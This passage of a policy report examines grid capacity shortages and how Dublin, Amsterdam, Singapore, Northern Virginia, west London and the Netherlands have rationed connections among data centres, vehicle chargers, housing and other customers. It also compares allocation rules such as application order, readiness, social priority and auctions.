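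A cheaper option is to secure only the land and permits early, because they take up most of the ten years but usually a much smaller share of the money. If they made up a tenth of the US$90 million, a company could prepare the whole project with US$9 million at risk and delay construction until customers had signed contracts. The remaining wait would then be about as long as the data centre takes to build, provided the company could also get a transformer in time. Dutch national and local governments have agreed to reserve space for grid equipment earlier in their land-use plans, which would remove part of the delay at almost no cost to electricity customers.

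### Getting more from existing lines

Network companies can often increase the capacity of equipment they already have in much less time than it takes to build more. The IEA gives these ranges:

| Measure | Extra capacity (IEA) | Time to put in place | How dependable the gain is | Share of the world's grid where it could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-based line ratings | 20–30% | 1–2 years | Low | 5–15% |
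| Weather-based transformer ratings | 5–15% | 1–2 years | Low | 5–15% |
| Power-flow control | 10–20% | 2–3 years | Medium | 10–20% |
| New conductors on existing towers | 50–100% | 3–4 years | High | 1–5% |
| Higher voltage on an existing line | 100–200% | 4–7 years | High | 1–5% |
| New high-voltage line | – | 7 years or more | High | – |

Heat usually limits how much power an overhead line can carry. Operators traditionally give each line a fixed rating that is safe on a hot day with little wind. On a cold or windy day, the line sheds heat faster and can carry more. With weather-based ratings, also called dynamic ratings, operators use sensors or weather data to calculate the limit for each hour.

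The same method can help at a substation. In the earlier example, the 20 MW data centre would have raised the load after a fault to 126 MVA, above the firm capacity of 120 MVA. A 5% higher rating would just cover the difference. This would work well if demand peaked on a freezing evening, but in New York it peaks in summer, when the transformer has the least capacity to spare. Planners therefore cannot count on the full gain when they promise a customer firm capacity.

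Power-flow control reduces the uneven loading of parallel lines seen around Utrecht. Devices on the lines change how easily current flows along each path, which shifts some of it onto the less loaded line. This works only where a parallel route has spare capacity, so it doesn't help a neighbourhood that depends on a single full substation.

Replacing the conductors gives a larger and more reliable increase. Newer types have a strong, light core that sags less when hot, so they can carry much more current on the same towers without coming too close to the ground. The company keeps its route and most of its towers, which avoids much of the dispute over land. It still has to switch off the line during the work, which can be difficult on a full grid. Raising the voltage can double or triple capacity, but it may require new transformers and more distance between the wires and nearby buildings.

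The gains in the table cannot all be added together, because several measures relieve the same limit. The IEA estimates that grid technologies of this kind could free enough capacity worldwide to connect 450–700 GW of projects at an advanced stage. More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting to connect, many of them wind farms, solar farms and batteries. The measures for overhead lines should help dense cities less than average, since most of their network is underground. Weather-based transformer ratings and upgrades to the overhead lines that bring power to the edge of the city could still help them.

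Grid operators can occasionally find spare capacity through more careful calculation. In Oostzaan, just north of Amsterdam, a detailed study found 180 MW that the operator could use without waiting for a new line or station. This was enough for all 271 customers on the local waiting list, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat. The ministry says a lot of work remains before waiting lists in the rest of the province can shrink much.

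## How have cities limited new data centres when power ran short?

When a grid reaches capacity years before new lines can be built, some customers have to go without the power they want. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have adopted rules restricting data centres. Northern Virginia and Santa Clara have no such rules, but developers there have had to wait for power, in some cases after finishing the building.

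| Place | What was scarce | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Transmission capacity, and now room for more generators | Very few new connections from 2021; since December 2025, new sites must bring their own generation | Sites with older contracts kept growing |
| Amsterdam | Grid capacity and land | A pause in 2019, then a limit on growth, then a stop | Projects with older permissions went ahead |
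| Singapore | Land and low-carbon power | A pause in 2019, then competitions for a fixed amount of capacity | A few approved projects, and a building boom across the border in Malaysia |
| Northern Virginia | Transmission lines | Longer waits | Continued fast growth |
| Santa Clara | The city utility's lines and substations | Longer waits | Finished buildings without power |

### How Dublin's grid filled up

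Dublin could take so many data centres because Ireland had built large power lines to the city decades earlier. The *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) by EirGrid, the national transmission operator, describes 220 and 400 kV circuits from the 1970s and 1980s, including two 400 kV lines from the Moneypoint power station in the west. These circuits gave the region spare capacity, so EirGrid could sign contracts for about 2 GW of data centres, most of them around Dublin, with little grid reinforcement. That capacity is now largely gone. If the data centres ever use all their contracted power, they will make up nearly a third of Irish demand.

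Data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, but their share is higher around the capital. They use roughly half of the metered electricity in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, an analysis by the law firm Philip Lee. The firm also cites estimates that 97% of Irish data centres are in Dublin, compared with 44% of Dutch data centres in Amsterdam.

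Ireland's grid is also small. Peak demand for the whole island is about 7.5 GW, and the grid has no alternating-current link to the rest of Europe to help steady it after a disturbance. The 3.8 GW of data centres that dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia in July 2026 would be about half of that peak. EirGrid reports that Irish data centres have already cut their demand abruptly when the voltage fluctuated, which disturbed the frequency of the whole system.

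### Four years with few new connections

In June 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), proposed limits on new data centre connections. EirGrid had by then agreed to connect data centres needing 1,800 MW and had applications for another 2,000 MW, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*.

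The final direction, issued in November 2021, required the network companies to consider whether a data centre was in a constrained area, whether it could bring its own generation or storage, and whether it would cut its demand when asked. They could offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system.

The regulator had said a moratorium was not appropriate. *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, by the law firm William Fry, argues that the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) describes a long period in which the companies made few new offers.

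The direction did little at first to slow the growth in electricity use. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, gives these figures for data centres across the country:

| Year | Electricity used (GWh) | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 GWh (22%) |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 GWh (32%) |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 GWh (31%) |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 GWh (20%) |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 GWh (10%) |
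| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 GWh (10%) |

The largest increase in data centres' electricity use came in 2022, the year after the direction, because sites with existing contracts were still filling up. From 2021 to 2025, data centres accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in Ireland's metered electricity use. FactCheckNI links the slower growth since 2024 to the lack of new connections. This is plausible, but large sites may also have been nearly full, or their owners may have been expanding elsewhere for other reasons. The national totals cannot separate these causes.

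The regulator, CRU, cites an EirGrid forecast that existing contracts alone will raise data centres' electricity use to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand. EirGrid forecast 9.4 TWh for 2025, but metered use was 7.7 TWh. The two figures may not count exactly the same sites, but a gap this large suggests that data centres are filling more slowly than EirGrid assumed. Even so, a parliamentary committee heard projections of about 35% by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

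### The decision of December 2025

On 12 December 2025 the regulator replaced the 2021 direction with more definite conditions. They apply only to data centres and depend on a site's maximum import capacity (MIC), the most power it may draw from the grid. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026) restates the thresholds:

| MIC of the site | Generation or storage it must provide | New renewable electricity |
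|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA or more, but below 10 MVA | A unit that shares the data centre's grid connection and covers its full MIC | At least 80% of annual use |
| 10 MVA or more | Plant on site or nearby that has its own connection and meter and covers the full MIC | At least 80% of annual use |

The exemption from the duty to provide generation ends at 1 MVA, and a site of exactly 10 MVA belongs in the top class. Developers cannot avoid these thresholds by splitting a large project into several small ones. Summaries of the decision differ on the limits. FactCheckNI mentions the duty only for sites above 10 MVA, which could suggest that all smaller sites are exempt.

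The generation must be new, available whenever the system needs it, and sold into the wholesale market. It therefore adds to everyone's supply, unlike the diesel generators that most data centres keep for emergencies. The operator also counts each plant at less than its full rating, which is called de-rating, because any plant may be out of service when needed. If a gas plant counted at 90% of its rating, for example, a data centre with a maximum import capacity of 100 MW would need about 111 MW of gas plant (100 / 0.9). A battery that runs down after a few hours would count for much less. The data centre cannot start up, or increase its demand, until enough of this plant is running.

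The renewable electricity must come from new Irish projects that have no state support. The developer can build them or sign a long-term contract to buy their output, and must reach the 80% share within six years of the site first receiving power. A data centre that draws 80 MW on average uses about 701 GWh a year, so it would need 561 GWh from new projects. That would take about 213 MW of wind turbines producing 30% of their rated output on average. The developer can count some of this capacity towards the generation requirement, after de-rating.

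The 80% is an annual figure, so a surplus in a windy month can offset a shortfall in a calm one, when gas plants would probably supply much of the power. According to Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026), three environmental groups argue that the decision would tie Ireland to gas for years, and on 27 April 2026 the High Court gave them permission to challenge it. EirGrid has warned developers that the case could change the rules and that they apply at their own risk.

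Data centres that follow the generation rules are exempt from mandatory orders to cut their demand when Ireland is short of power. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains that the generation requirement replaced an earlier proposal to make data centres' demand flexible. The network company can reduce a site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid, if the generating plant proves unreliable or the data centre misses the renewable target.

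The new process makes speculative requests harder. A developer needs a planning application that the authorities have accepted as valid, and a binding agreement with the owner of the associated power plant. The first instalment of the application fee is €7,000, while Texas asks for US$50,000 per megawatt in security. The main obstacle for a speculator is therefore arranging a power plant. EirGrid expects to make an offer in about seven and a half months if the associated plants already have offers, and in up to 18 months if they have only just applied.

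Serious developers need the data centre, the power plant and the renewable projects all to succeed. Philip Lee points out that all of them need planning permission, in a country where appeals and court challenges are common. The power plant may also be hard to finance. Owners of new plants can normally get a ten-year contract from the Irish capacity market, which pays them to be available, but a plant tied to a data centre can bid for only one year at a time, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*.

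### Why Dublin is still closed

The remaining condition is location. The network company must check whether the grid can take both the data centre and its generation at the chosen place. Whether the generation counts as "nearby" depends on the network, not on distance. The developer should first try to connect both at the same substation.

New data centres must provide a generator, but EirGrid cannot connect more generators to Dublin's 110 and 220 kV networks. When a short circuit occurs, all the generators in the area feed current into it, and circuit breakers can interrupt only so much current. These fault currents are already a serious problem in Dublin, so EirGrid considers the greater Dublin area "fully constrained".

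EirGrid plans more 400 kV lines around the city. Some generation could then move to the higher voltage, and engineers could divide the 220 kV network into sections so that fewer generators feed current into any short circuit. Solving the short-circuit problem would not be enough to allow new data centres in the city again, because large power flows could also overload the region's existing lines and transformers.

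During the consultation, critics said that a test based on constrained areas would in effect continue the moratorium. They have been right about Dublin so far. Some older applications may still succeed, because EirGrid applies the 2021 direction to those it received before the decision. William Fry describes the new rules as covering existing applications too, but EirGrid's account is safer to rely on because EirGrid processes the applications.

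Other Irish cities have little spare grid capacity. EirGrid estimates that Galway, Limerick and Cork could each take 50 to 100 MW, or 150 to 300 MW in total, while developers have expressed interest in a further 6 GW. Crews already have years of work planned at many of their substations, so new connections there will probably have to wait until the mid-2030s. An earlier estimate of 300 MW outside Dublin assumed that Dublin's existing data centres would stop growing at 1.3 GW, well below the 2 GW in their contracts.

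The Irish government would like the largest data centres to be closer to their power supply. Matheson describes a January 2026 plan for "green energy parks", where very large electricity users would be near renewable generation, especially from 2030 onwards.

### Amsterdam's pause, limit and stop

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres in July 2019 because data centres were taking up land and grid capacity needed for other uses. A year later Amsterdam allowed them again in a few districts, but capped their growth at 670 MVA by 2030 and their PUE at 1.2. At a power factor of 0.95, 670 MVA is about 637 MW. That can support 530 MW of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.2, about a quarter more than the 424 MW it would support at the European average of 1.5.

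The city has since stopped accepting new data centres. Projects with older permissions could still go ahead, including one for Microsoft, so electricity demand does not stop growing immediately. As in Dublin, developers who applied early keep an advantage over later ones whose projects may be more useful or efficient.

Sources disagree about whether Amsterdam will consider new applications again in 2030 or 2035. Applying in 2030 would not guarantee a connection. A developer who needed a new station could wait until the late 2030s because Dutch high-voltage projects take so long, unless the network company had already started work.

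A separate Dutch national rule confines new hyperscale data centres with 70 MW or more of computing equipment to a few places in the north, as Philip Lee notes. This keeps them away from Amsterdam, but only the city's own policy prevents several 50 MW sites from clustering there.

### Singapore's competitions

Singapore has very little land and makes nearly all its electricity from natural gas, so more data centres increase emissions as well as electricity demand. Estimates of how much power Singapore's data centres use vary widely. A ranking by the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, cited by FactCheckNI, puts their share of the country's grid electricity at 19.5%, second only to Ireland. The Singapore government's figure for 2020 was about 7%. The same ranking puts Britain's share at 5.8%, more than twice the estimate by Britain's own system operator.

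Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It later invited proposals for a fixed amount of capacity and chose among them by energy efficiency and economic value. In the first round, in 2023, four projects shared about 80 MW. The second round, which opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 MW and also asked for low-carbon energy.

Unlike the approaches in Dublin and Amsterdam, a competition lets a better project win even if its developer applied later. But officials have to judge which project is better. They can compare power usage effectiveness (PUE) fairly easily, but a site with an excellent PUE may use old, inefficient chips or do work that could be done anywhere. A data centre's value to the wider economy is much harder to measure, and applicants have an incentive to exaggerate it.

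Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Few cities have a neighbour like Johor, which had more land and power and is close enough for most cloud services, including many that need paired sites.

### Waiting for power in Virginia and California

In July 2022 Dominion, the utility that serves most of Northern Virginia, told developers in eastern Loudoun County that some new data centres might not get full power until 2026. It had enough generation but too few transmission lines into the area. Dominion soon resumed some connections while it built more lines, but by 2024 it warned that the largest new sites could wait up to seven years.

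The region kept growing despite the delays. The data centres that Dominion supplies reached a peak demand of 4 GW in 2025, about twice the total data-centre capacity under contract in Ireland. Virginia is part of a much larger grid, so Dominion could bring in power from elsewhere once the local lines were ready. Ireland has few links to other countries, so it would need more power plants as well as more lines.

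In late 2025, two finished data centres in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, stood empty because the city's own utility could not yet supply them. Each was designed for about 48 MW. The utility was spending about US$450 million on upgrades that it expected to complete by 2028. The owners had already paid for land and buildings that earned nothing while they waited, whereas an Irish developer who is refused a connection can abandon the project before building anything.

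Waiting lists also ration grid capacity, but without anyone deciding who should get priority. A hospital or bus depot that applies after several data centres may have to wait behind them. A government can use a formal restriction to reserve capacity for such customers, if it is willing to say which customers matter more.

### Local votes against data centres

Voters who refused data centres in American local votes on 3 November 2026 cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People can raise these objections even where the grid has plenty of spare capacity, so the votes may limit where companies build, but they are not evidence that a grid is full.

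The two issues partly overlap. A utility that expands its network for data centres may pass some of the cost on to households, and a developer who cannot get a grid connection may install gas turbines that pollute the air nearby. But a new substation would not resolve a complaint about water. Similarly, Loudoun County's 2025 decision to end automatic approval for data centres in some zones mostly concerned land use rather than power.

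### Are the restrictions worth their cost?

Security of supply is the best argument for limits, particularly in Ireland. Data centres there grew faster than the country built power plants and lines, and a shortage of generation affects every customer in the country. Requiring developers to bring a new power plant means they add less to the shortage, but it cannot relieve local congestion, and in Dublin it makes one part of that congestion worse.

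Restrictions can also keep capacity for homes, heat pumps and other businesses. Data centres can take this capacity quickly, and they used up the supply point at Castlebaggot before it was finished. Other businesses may employ more people for each megawatt, as the Irish pharmaceutical plant did. Restrictions bring these benefits only where other customers can use the capacity a data centre would have taken. If the limit is the short-circuit level, refusing a data centre and its generator does not necessarily free a megawatt for anyone else.

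The evidence on household bills is less certain. Research for Friends of the Earth, which campaigns against data centre expansion, found that data centres may have cost the average Irish household an extra €360 between 2015 and 2023, or about €40 a year. Its estimate for 2025 to 2034 is €295 to €644, or roughly €30 to €64 a year. The energy regulator for Northern Ireland, which shares a wholesale electricity market with the Republic, told FactCheckNI that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one factor on prices. Gas prices and the weather also matter, and extra demand can sometimes use wind power that would otherwise be wasted. Another report found that households pay disproportionately more for electricity than large data centres, according to The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026). A government could address that by changing electricity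 charges, without refusing any connections.

The industry, however, says that Ireland is losing investment. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says that grid delays deter developers and that the government could solve the problem with the "stroke of a pen". A policy change could speed up approvals, but it would not increase the current that Dublin's circuit breakers can interrupt.

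Companies appear to be looking elsewhere. *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (The Irish Times, July 2026) put Dublin's share of capacity across five large western European markets at 15%, behind London at 39% and Frankfurt and Paris at 18% each. That leaves 10% for the fifth, presumably Amsterdam. These shares do not show how much investment Dublin or Amsterdam lost because of the restrictions, since London and Frankfurt also have crowded grids. Lost projects are also hard to count because duplicate applications inflate the total.

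Some of the demand that a city refuses will appear elsewhere, as it did in Johor and perhaps in Belgium. The city may still benefit, because its grid gets time to catch up. A data centre that leaves Dublin for a region with spare lines and plenty of low-carbon power relieves a real shortage, but one that goes to another crowded city, or to a place that burns more coal, mostly moves the problem there.

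## Do data centres and vehicle chargers compete for the same capacity?

Turning away a data centre makes room for vehicle chargers only if both would use the same overloaded equipment. A large data centre usually connects at or near the supply point, where transmission lines feed the local network, and a kerbside charger much further down. Whether they compete depends on where the shortage is:

| Equipment that is full | Do a large data centre and a street charger compete? |
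|---|---|
| Street cable or transformer | No, because the data centre does not draw power through it |
| Neighbourhood substation | Only if the data centre connects to the same substation |
| Supply point, or the transmission lines behind it | Yes, along with every other new customer they serve |

The 500 kVA street transformer in the earlier example could support another 71 cars. After that, the next household that wanted a charger would have to wait for a larger transformer, even if a data centre across town closed.

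The substation with three 60 MVA transformers had 14 MW to spare at its peak. That could supply a 14 MW data centre or, at 1.4 kW each, about 10,000 home chargers, but not both at that peak. There is less conflict late at night. If other customers' demand fell to 60 MW, the substation could supply the data centre and still have 40 MW left. Over five hours, that would provide 200 MWh, enough to give more than 28,000 cars 7 kWh each. But the network company can count on this only if something makes the chargers wait until the evening peak has passed.

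### West London's grid was full on paper

In west London, data centres and large charging sites competed for the same capacity, because the shortage was at the supply points and on the transmission network feeding them. The Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints* (2023) describes that network as "contractually" but not "physically" full. Customers had signed contracts for all the remaining capacity, but the power flowing was still within the network's limits.

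The Greater London Authority's *West London Local Area Energy Plan* (2023), which Arup prepared, found that data centres and redevelopment had reserved much of the area's future capacity. It counted 22 data centres with a combined IT load of 273 MW and estimated that they used 18% of west London's electricity.

SSEN, the distribution company, accepted 1,327 connection applications at its six supply points in the year to March 2023, up 250% on the year before. The Ealing supply point still had capacity in June 2022. A year later, the completion dates for the transmission upgrades at Ealing and Willesden had moved to 2037, from 2025 and 2026 respectively. National Grid, which owns the transmission network, blamed the growing number of applications and said that planning approval for this kind of work typically takes eight to ten years.

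Fairly small projects had to wait too. In the London Assembly's *Written evidence for Planning and Regeneration Committee* (2025), the Greater London Authority explains that a new customer that needs more than 1 MVA, enough for about 200 homes, triggers a study of the effect on the transmission network. If the study finds that the network needs an upgrade, the customer waits for it. In May 2025 NESO and Ofgem raised the threshold to 5 MVA for power generators, but not for customers.

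A 22 kW kerbside charger is far below the 1 MVA limit, and in 2022 the Greater London Authority expected that charge points could still go ahead, case by case. A 3 MW rapid-charging hub is well above the limit, as is a large bus depot. The data centres therefore competed much more with large charging sites than with kerbside chargers.

### How stalled projects got power

The network companies found several ways to connect customers before 2037:

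| Measure | Start | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Small connections | August 2022 | Projects that need less than 1 MVA in total can connect |
| Phased connections | April 2023 | Projects can add up to 1 MVA a year, to a total of 10 MVA over ten years |
| Larger phases | March 2024 | Some projects can add more each year, for example 2 MVA in each of three years |
| Reclaimed capacity | 2024 | SSEN offers waiting customers the capacity that earlier ones have not used |

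Phased grid connections suit housing because developers usually build and sell an estate over several years. They suit a rapid-charging hub less well because it needs most of its power on opening day. If capacity were released at 1 MVA a year, a 3 MW hub would take more than three years to reach full power. The Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints* (2024) lists rapid chargers, hospitals and leisure centres among the projects for which larger phases were especially important.

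Phased connections get around only the transmission shortage. Where the local network is also full, the limits are much lower, according to the Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* (2025). A project that would otherwise wait for work on the high-voltage network can get up to 278 kVA, enough for one 150 kW charger but not two.

SSEN found more capacity by checking whether customers were using what they had reserved. Some had cancelled, and others had never filled their buildings or made the investments they had planned. SSEN studied three supply points and offered the unused capacity to waiting customers, taking account of their place in the queue, their timing and the size of their request. It was able to offer capacity or an earlier date to all 34 developers on a list from the Greater London Authority. It also tried to buy flexible demand, but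 got less than it wanted.

By February 2025, the authority had helped stalled sites with planning permission for 11,690 homes to secure power, nearly all of those it knew about. It had also helped a hospital extension, a leisure centre and three Transport for London charging sites for buses, taxis and private vehicles to do so. A wider count in September 2025, which included schemes that had not needed the authority's direct help, reached 49 housing schemes with 21,643 homes. The authority was then still helping three projects.

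These are the authority's figures for a programme it helped to run. They probably miss some projects, because connection offers are confidential and the authority relied largely on developers and boroughs to report problems. They also include homes that have a secured connection but may be years from completion.

At 200 homes per MVA, 11,690 homes need about 58 MVA, little more than half of what one 100 MW data centre would draw. In March 2024 all the phased connections totalled only 10.5 MVA. A small amount of spare capacity can therefore let thousands of homes and a few charging sites connect, but it hardly helps a large data centre. The technology trade association techUK told the London Assembly that phased offers are often impractical for data centres, which need a reliable supply around the clock.

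Some of this spare capacity may also disappear if data centres and other customers start using everything they have reserved. The Greater London Authority still considers the 2037 transmission upgrades necessary.

### Were data centres to blame?

The data centre industry objected to newspaper coverage of the shortage in 2022. techUK (2022) rejected the "adversarial framing" of data centres against housing and said that its own members had been suffering delays for months. Data Center Dynamics' *GLA wants to change applications process to ease West London power crisis* reported that both builders and data centres denied there was any problem. *Energy vampires*, a response by the data centre company Kao Data to a nickname in the Telegraph, points out that nobody had banned new homes and compares data centres with other large users, such as a brewery that uses 20 GWh a year.

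The brewery comparison is weak. A brewery that uses 20 GWh a year draws 2.3 MW on average. The 22 data centres in the west London energy plan average about 12 MW of IT load, so one running at that level would use as much electricity as about five such breweries, not counting cooling. Builders' denials are also hard to reconcile with the dozens of stalled projects that the authority later recorded.

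The industry has a stronger case when it blames the rules. SSEN served applicants in the order they applied, and BBC News' *New homes may be delayed by power grid capacity* reported that electricity companies were not allowed to put housing ahead of other projects. Data centres applied earlier. A site without power is useless to them, so they secure a connection many years before the local council hears of the project. Housing developers often wait until they have planning permission. By the time a council approves an estate, a data centre it knows nothing about may already hold the capacity.

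In 2022 techUK argued that allocating grid connections first come, first served is suitable only while the power supply can keep growing. The Greater London Authority wants network companies to invest before customers apply. Data centres took much of the capacity, but the queue rules and slow upgrades made that a problem for other customers.

The authority also asked data centres to give back some capacity. techUK's *Roundtable note* (2022) describes a meeting with network companies that December. Participants thought large commercial sites might be able to release 1 to 5 MVA, enough for roughly 200 to 1,000 homes, although the sites had promised power to their tenants. The released capacity would have helped only customers on the same part of the network, and SSEN could not have reserved it for housing. Six months later, the authority had received only a limited response from data centre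 operators.

Some newer data centres avoid the local queue by running long cables to substations elsewhere. These cables may cross several boroughs or enter the area of UK Power Networks, which serves most of London. A data centre can therefore use up capacity in a borough that has no data centres. The cables also take up scarce space under roads and bridges, which network companies may later need for other customers.

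### London's plans for data centres

*Gridlocked*, a London Assembly committee report published in December 2025, identified growing electricity demand, including from data centres, as a key factor in housing delays (London Assembly, *Data Centres delay housing delivery*, 2025). The committee asked the government to create a separate planning category for data centres so that councils could plan for their power demand, and asked the mayor for a dedicated data centre policy.

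The committee cited forecasts that London's data centre sector would grow by 200% to 600%. Buro Happold's *London’s Data Centre Future Growth Forecasts and Strategic Insights* (2025), commissioned by the Greater London Authority, forecasts higher growth of 700% to 1,000%, from about 1 GW in 2025 to between 8 and 11 GW by 2050. Buro Happold acknowledges significant uncertainty, and it based its range partly on grid connection data, which may include projects that nobody will build.

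The shortage has so far delayed housing mainly in west London. The Greater London Authority said in 2025 that it had not seen comparable delays elsewhere in the city. Large users such as data centres faced late connection dates throughout London, and Buro Happold puts their wait at seven to 13 years.

The draft London Plan, which was out for consultation in September 2026, includes the city's first separate policy on data centres. Boroughs would have to identify suitable locations based partly on electricity and water capacity, according to the London Assembly's *Scrutinising the London Plan* (2026). The draft plan also sets a target of 558,000 new homes in ten years. The data centre policy could steer new sites away from the most crowded supply points. But the mayor has no power over the connection queue, and a planning policy would not take back capacity that data centres already hold.

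### Utrecht's freeze has other causes

Utrecht's shortage is also high up the network, so new customers of every size compete for the remaining capacity. Data centres seem to have contributed little to the shortage. Many new data centres should have raised annual consumption as well as peak demand, but in the wider region only peak demand has kept rising.

Rooftop solar panels could hide some growth in consumption, because they reduce the energy a region takes from the grid over a year but supply little power on a winter evening. Still, the pattern fits heat pumps and vehicle chargers better, as Arup suspected. Stedin's *Growing pressure on the electricity grid is now affecting households too* (2026), from the distribution company that serves Utrecht, attributes the pressure to the electrification of homes, industry, transport and public services, and does not mention data centres. Dutch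 data centres are concentrated around Amsterdam, which has stopped accepting new ones.

In July 2026 Stedin announced a temporary pause on new and larger connections for households and businesses in parts of Utrecht, but gave no end date. Lasting relief depends on new high-voltage equipment, including a planned substation called Utrecht-Noord, and the region's grid expansion is not due until at least 2033.

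Stedin gained 107 MVA of capacity from larger high-voltage substations in the first half of 2026, though three other substations were late. Stedin says the added capacity is enough for more than 30,000 new homes. It covers Stedin's whole area, including Rotterdam and Zeeland, so it helps Utrecht only where it relieves the full part of the network.

### The single Dutch waiting list

Until July 2026, Dutch network companies put only large users on the waiting list. They reserved some capacity for small users, whose connections are at most 3 × 80 amps. At 230 volts that is about 55 kW, enough for a home, a shop or a kerbside charging post with two 22 kW sockets. Small users could always connect, but the reserve left less capacity for large users, including those with a strong social claim to it. RVO's *Priority during power grid shortage*, a guide from a Dutch government agency, gives hospitals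 as an example.

Since 1 July 2026, large and small users have shared one list, and the new procedure should be fully in use by January 2027. Customers normally get capacity in the order they applied. In congested areas, however, three groups of customers can ask for priority, whatever their size. The first group frees up capacity for others, for example by storing energy. The second covers safety and emergency care, including the police, the fire brigade and defence. The third covers basic needs such as housing and education. Small users with priority can still use what remains of the reserve.

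Public chargers have no social priority, and data centres are not on RVO's list of priority groups either. A kerbside charger that could have counted on a connection in June 2026 now has to wait behind new homes and schools if the area is congested. A company whose cars can feed power back into the grid, as We Drive Solar's already do with Stedin in Utrecht, might argue that it relieves congestion, but an ordinary charger only adds demand.

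A customer with priority may still have to wait where the grid has no capacity left. Priority also helps less as more customers receive it. The Dutch regulator, ACM, gave priority to more social sectors in January 2026, which moved everyone without priority further back in the queue.

### Who loses when public chargers have to wait

Before the new list began, the Dutch research organisation TNO studied what would happen if small users had to wait as well as large ones. The waiting list for large users had grown by nearly 20% in a year. TNO's *Queue on the power grid could slow down the mobility transition* (2025) summarises the study, done for MRA Elektrisch, an electric transport programme in the Amsterdam region.

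TNO concluded that a waiting list would delay public chargers and therefore slow the switch to electric cars. It calls the study an initial exploration of the effects on "broad welfare", which includes who gains and loses. The main findings describe the direction of these effects rather than their size, and they are predictions, since TNO published them eight months before the single list took effect. The client has an interest in more chargers, but the basic conclusion is hard to dispute because a charger cannot operate without a grid connection.

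People who already have an electric car and a private driveway would lose least, as would those whose existing connection is large enough for a charger. A common Dutch household connection of 3 × 25 amps can deliver about 17 kW, enough for an 11 kW charger when the rest of the house is using little. The owner needs nothing from the network company, so doesn't have to join the waiting list. People who park on the street depend on new public chargers, and TNO expects electric driving to become less accessible to them. Small businesses with company cars face the same problem.

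A waiting list for connections does little to limit charging at homes that already have enough capacity, even though uncontrolled charging there can add to the same evening peak. It may also delay public chargers that an operator could slow down at busy times. TNO suggests considering other measures alongside or instead of a list, including smarter grid management, sharing energy between users, and placing public chargers where they add less to the peak.

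Hauliers may be the least able to adapt, and they have reported waits of up to ten years for a grid connection. A depot where 20 lorries charge at 100 kW each needs up to 2 MW, about 36 times the limit for a small user. A haulier could send its lorries to public rapid chargers instead, but this takes up drivers' time, and new charging hubs may be on the same waiting list.

### Who benefits from each way of sharing capacity?

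The choice of rule can completely change who gets power. Suppose a supply point has 16 MW left and five customers have applied, in this order:

1. A data centre needs 15 MW but has no planning permission yet.
2. A bus depot needs 8 MW and is ready to build.
3. An estate of 1,000 homes needs 5 MW and is ready to build.
4. A rapid-charging hub needs 3 MW and is ready to build.
5. A hospital extension needs 3 MW but is still waiting for funding.

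If each customer needs all of its power at once, the outcomes are:

| Rule | Who connects | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Order of application | Data centre | Bus depot, homes, charging hub, hospital |
| Readiness to build | Bus depot, homes, charging hub | Data centre, hospital |
| Social priority, then order of application | Homes, hospital, bus depot | Data centre, charging hub |
| Highest price | Probably the data centre | Probably everyone else |

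Under social priority, the homes and the hospital take 8 MW. The data centre is next but cannot use the remaining 8 MW, so the bus depot gets it.

Allocating grid capacity in order of application is simple and leaves officials little room for favouritism. It benefits speculators, as well as customers that know their needs years ahead and can afford to hold a place. Data centres are more likely to be such customers than charging companies or housing associations.

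A readiness test reduces the advantage of booking early. Housing developers who apply after getting planning permission should do well, as should a charging company with a lease and a contractor. techUK supports such a test, combined with priority for strategically important projects. West London Business, a local business group, also welcomes it but warns that important projects with slower funding could miss out, as the hospital does here. The test also doesn't measure social value, so a well-prepared data centre could still take nearly all the capacity.

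Social priority rules give some uses grid capacity before others, so somebody has to decide which uses matter most. The Dutch list puts homes ahead of the public chargers that some of their residents will need. Adding public chargers to the list would help drivers without driveways, but businesses already waiting for capacity would wait longer.

Phased connections, as in west London, also act as an allocation rule because they favour customers that can start small. If each of the five customers could take 1 MW a year, the homes could connect as builders finished them and the charging hub could open with six of its 20 chargers, but the data centre would need 15 years to reach full power.

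Neither London nor the Netherlands auctions its scarce grid connections, but some evidence suggests that data centres would outbid vehicle chargers. The Greater London Authority found that the cost of very long cables does not deter data centres. The Colne Valley Regional Park, a conservation body that opposes data centres near the Iver substation, told the London Assembly that data centres had paid large sums in advance for connections there. A network company could spend the proceeds of an auction on upgrades, and a high price would discourage speculators.

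Public services and charging companies would struggle to match those bids. At a hypothetical price of £500,000 per megawatt, capacity for the 3 MW hub would cost £1.5 million, or £75,000 for each of its 20 chargers. The charging company would probably pass at least part of this on to drivers, many of whom cannot charge at home.

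## How much room can flexible demand free on a full grid?

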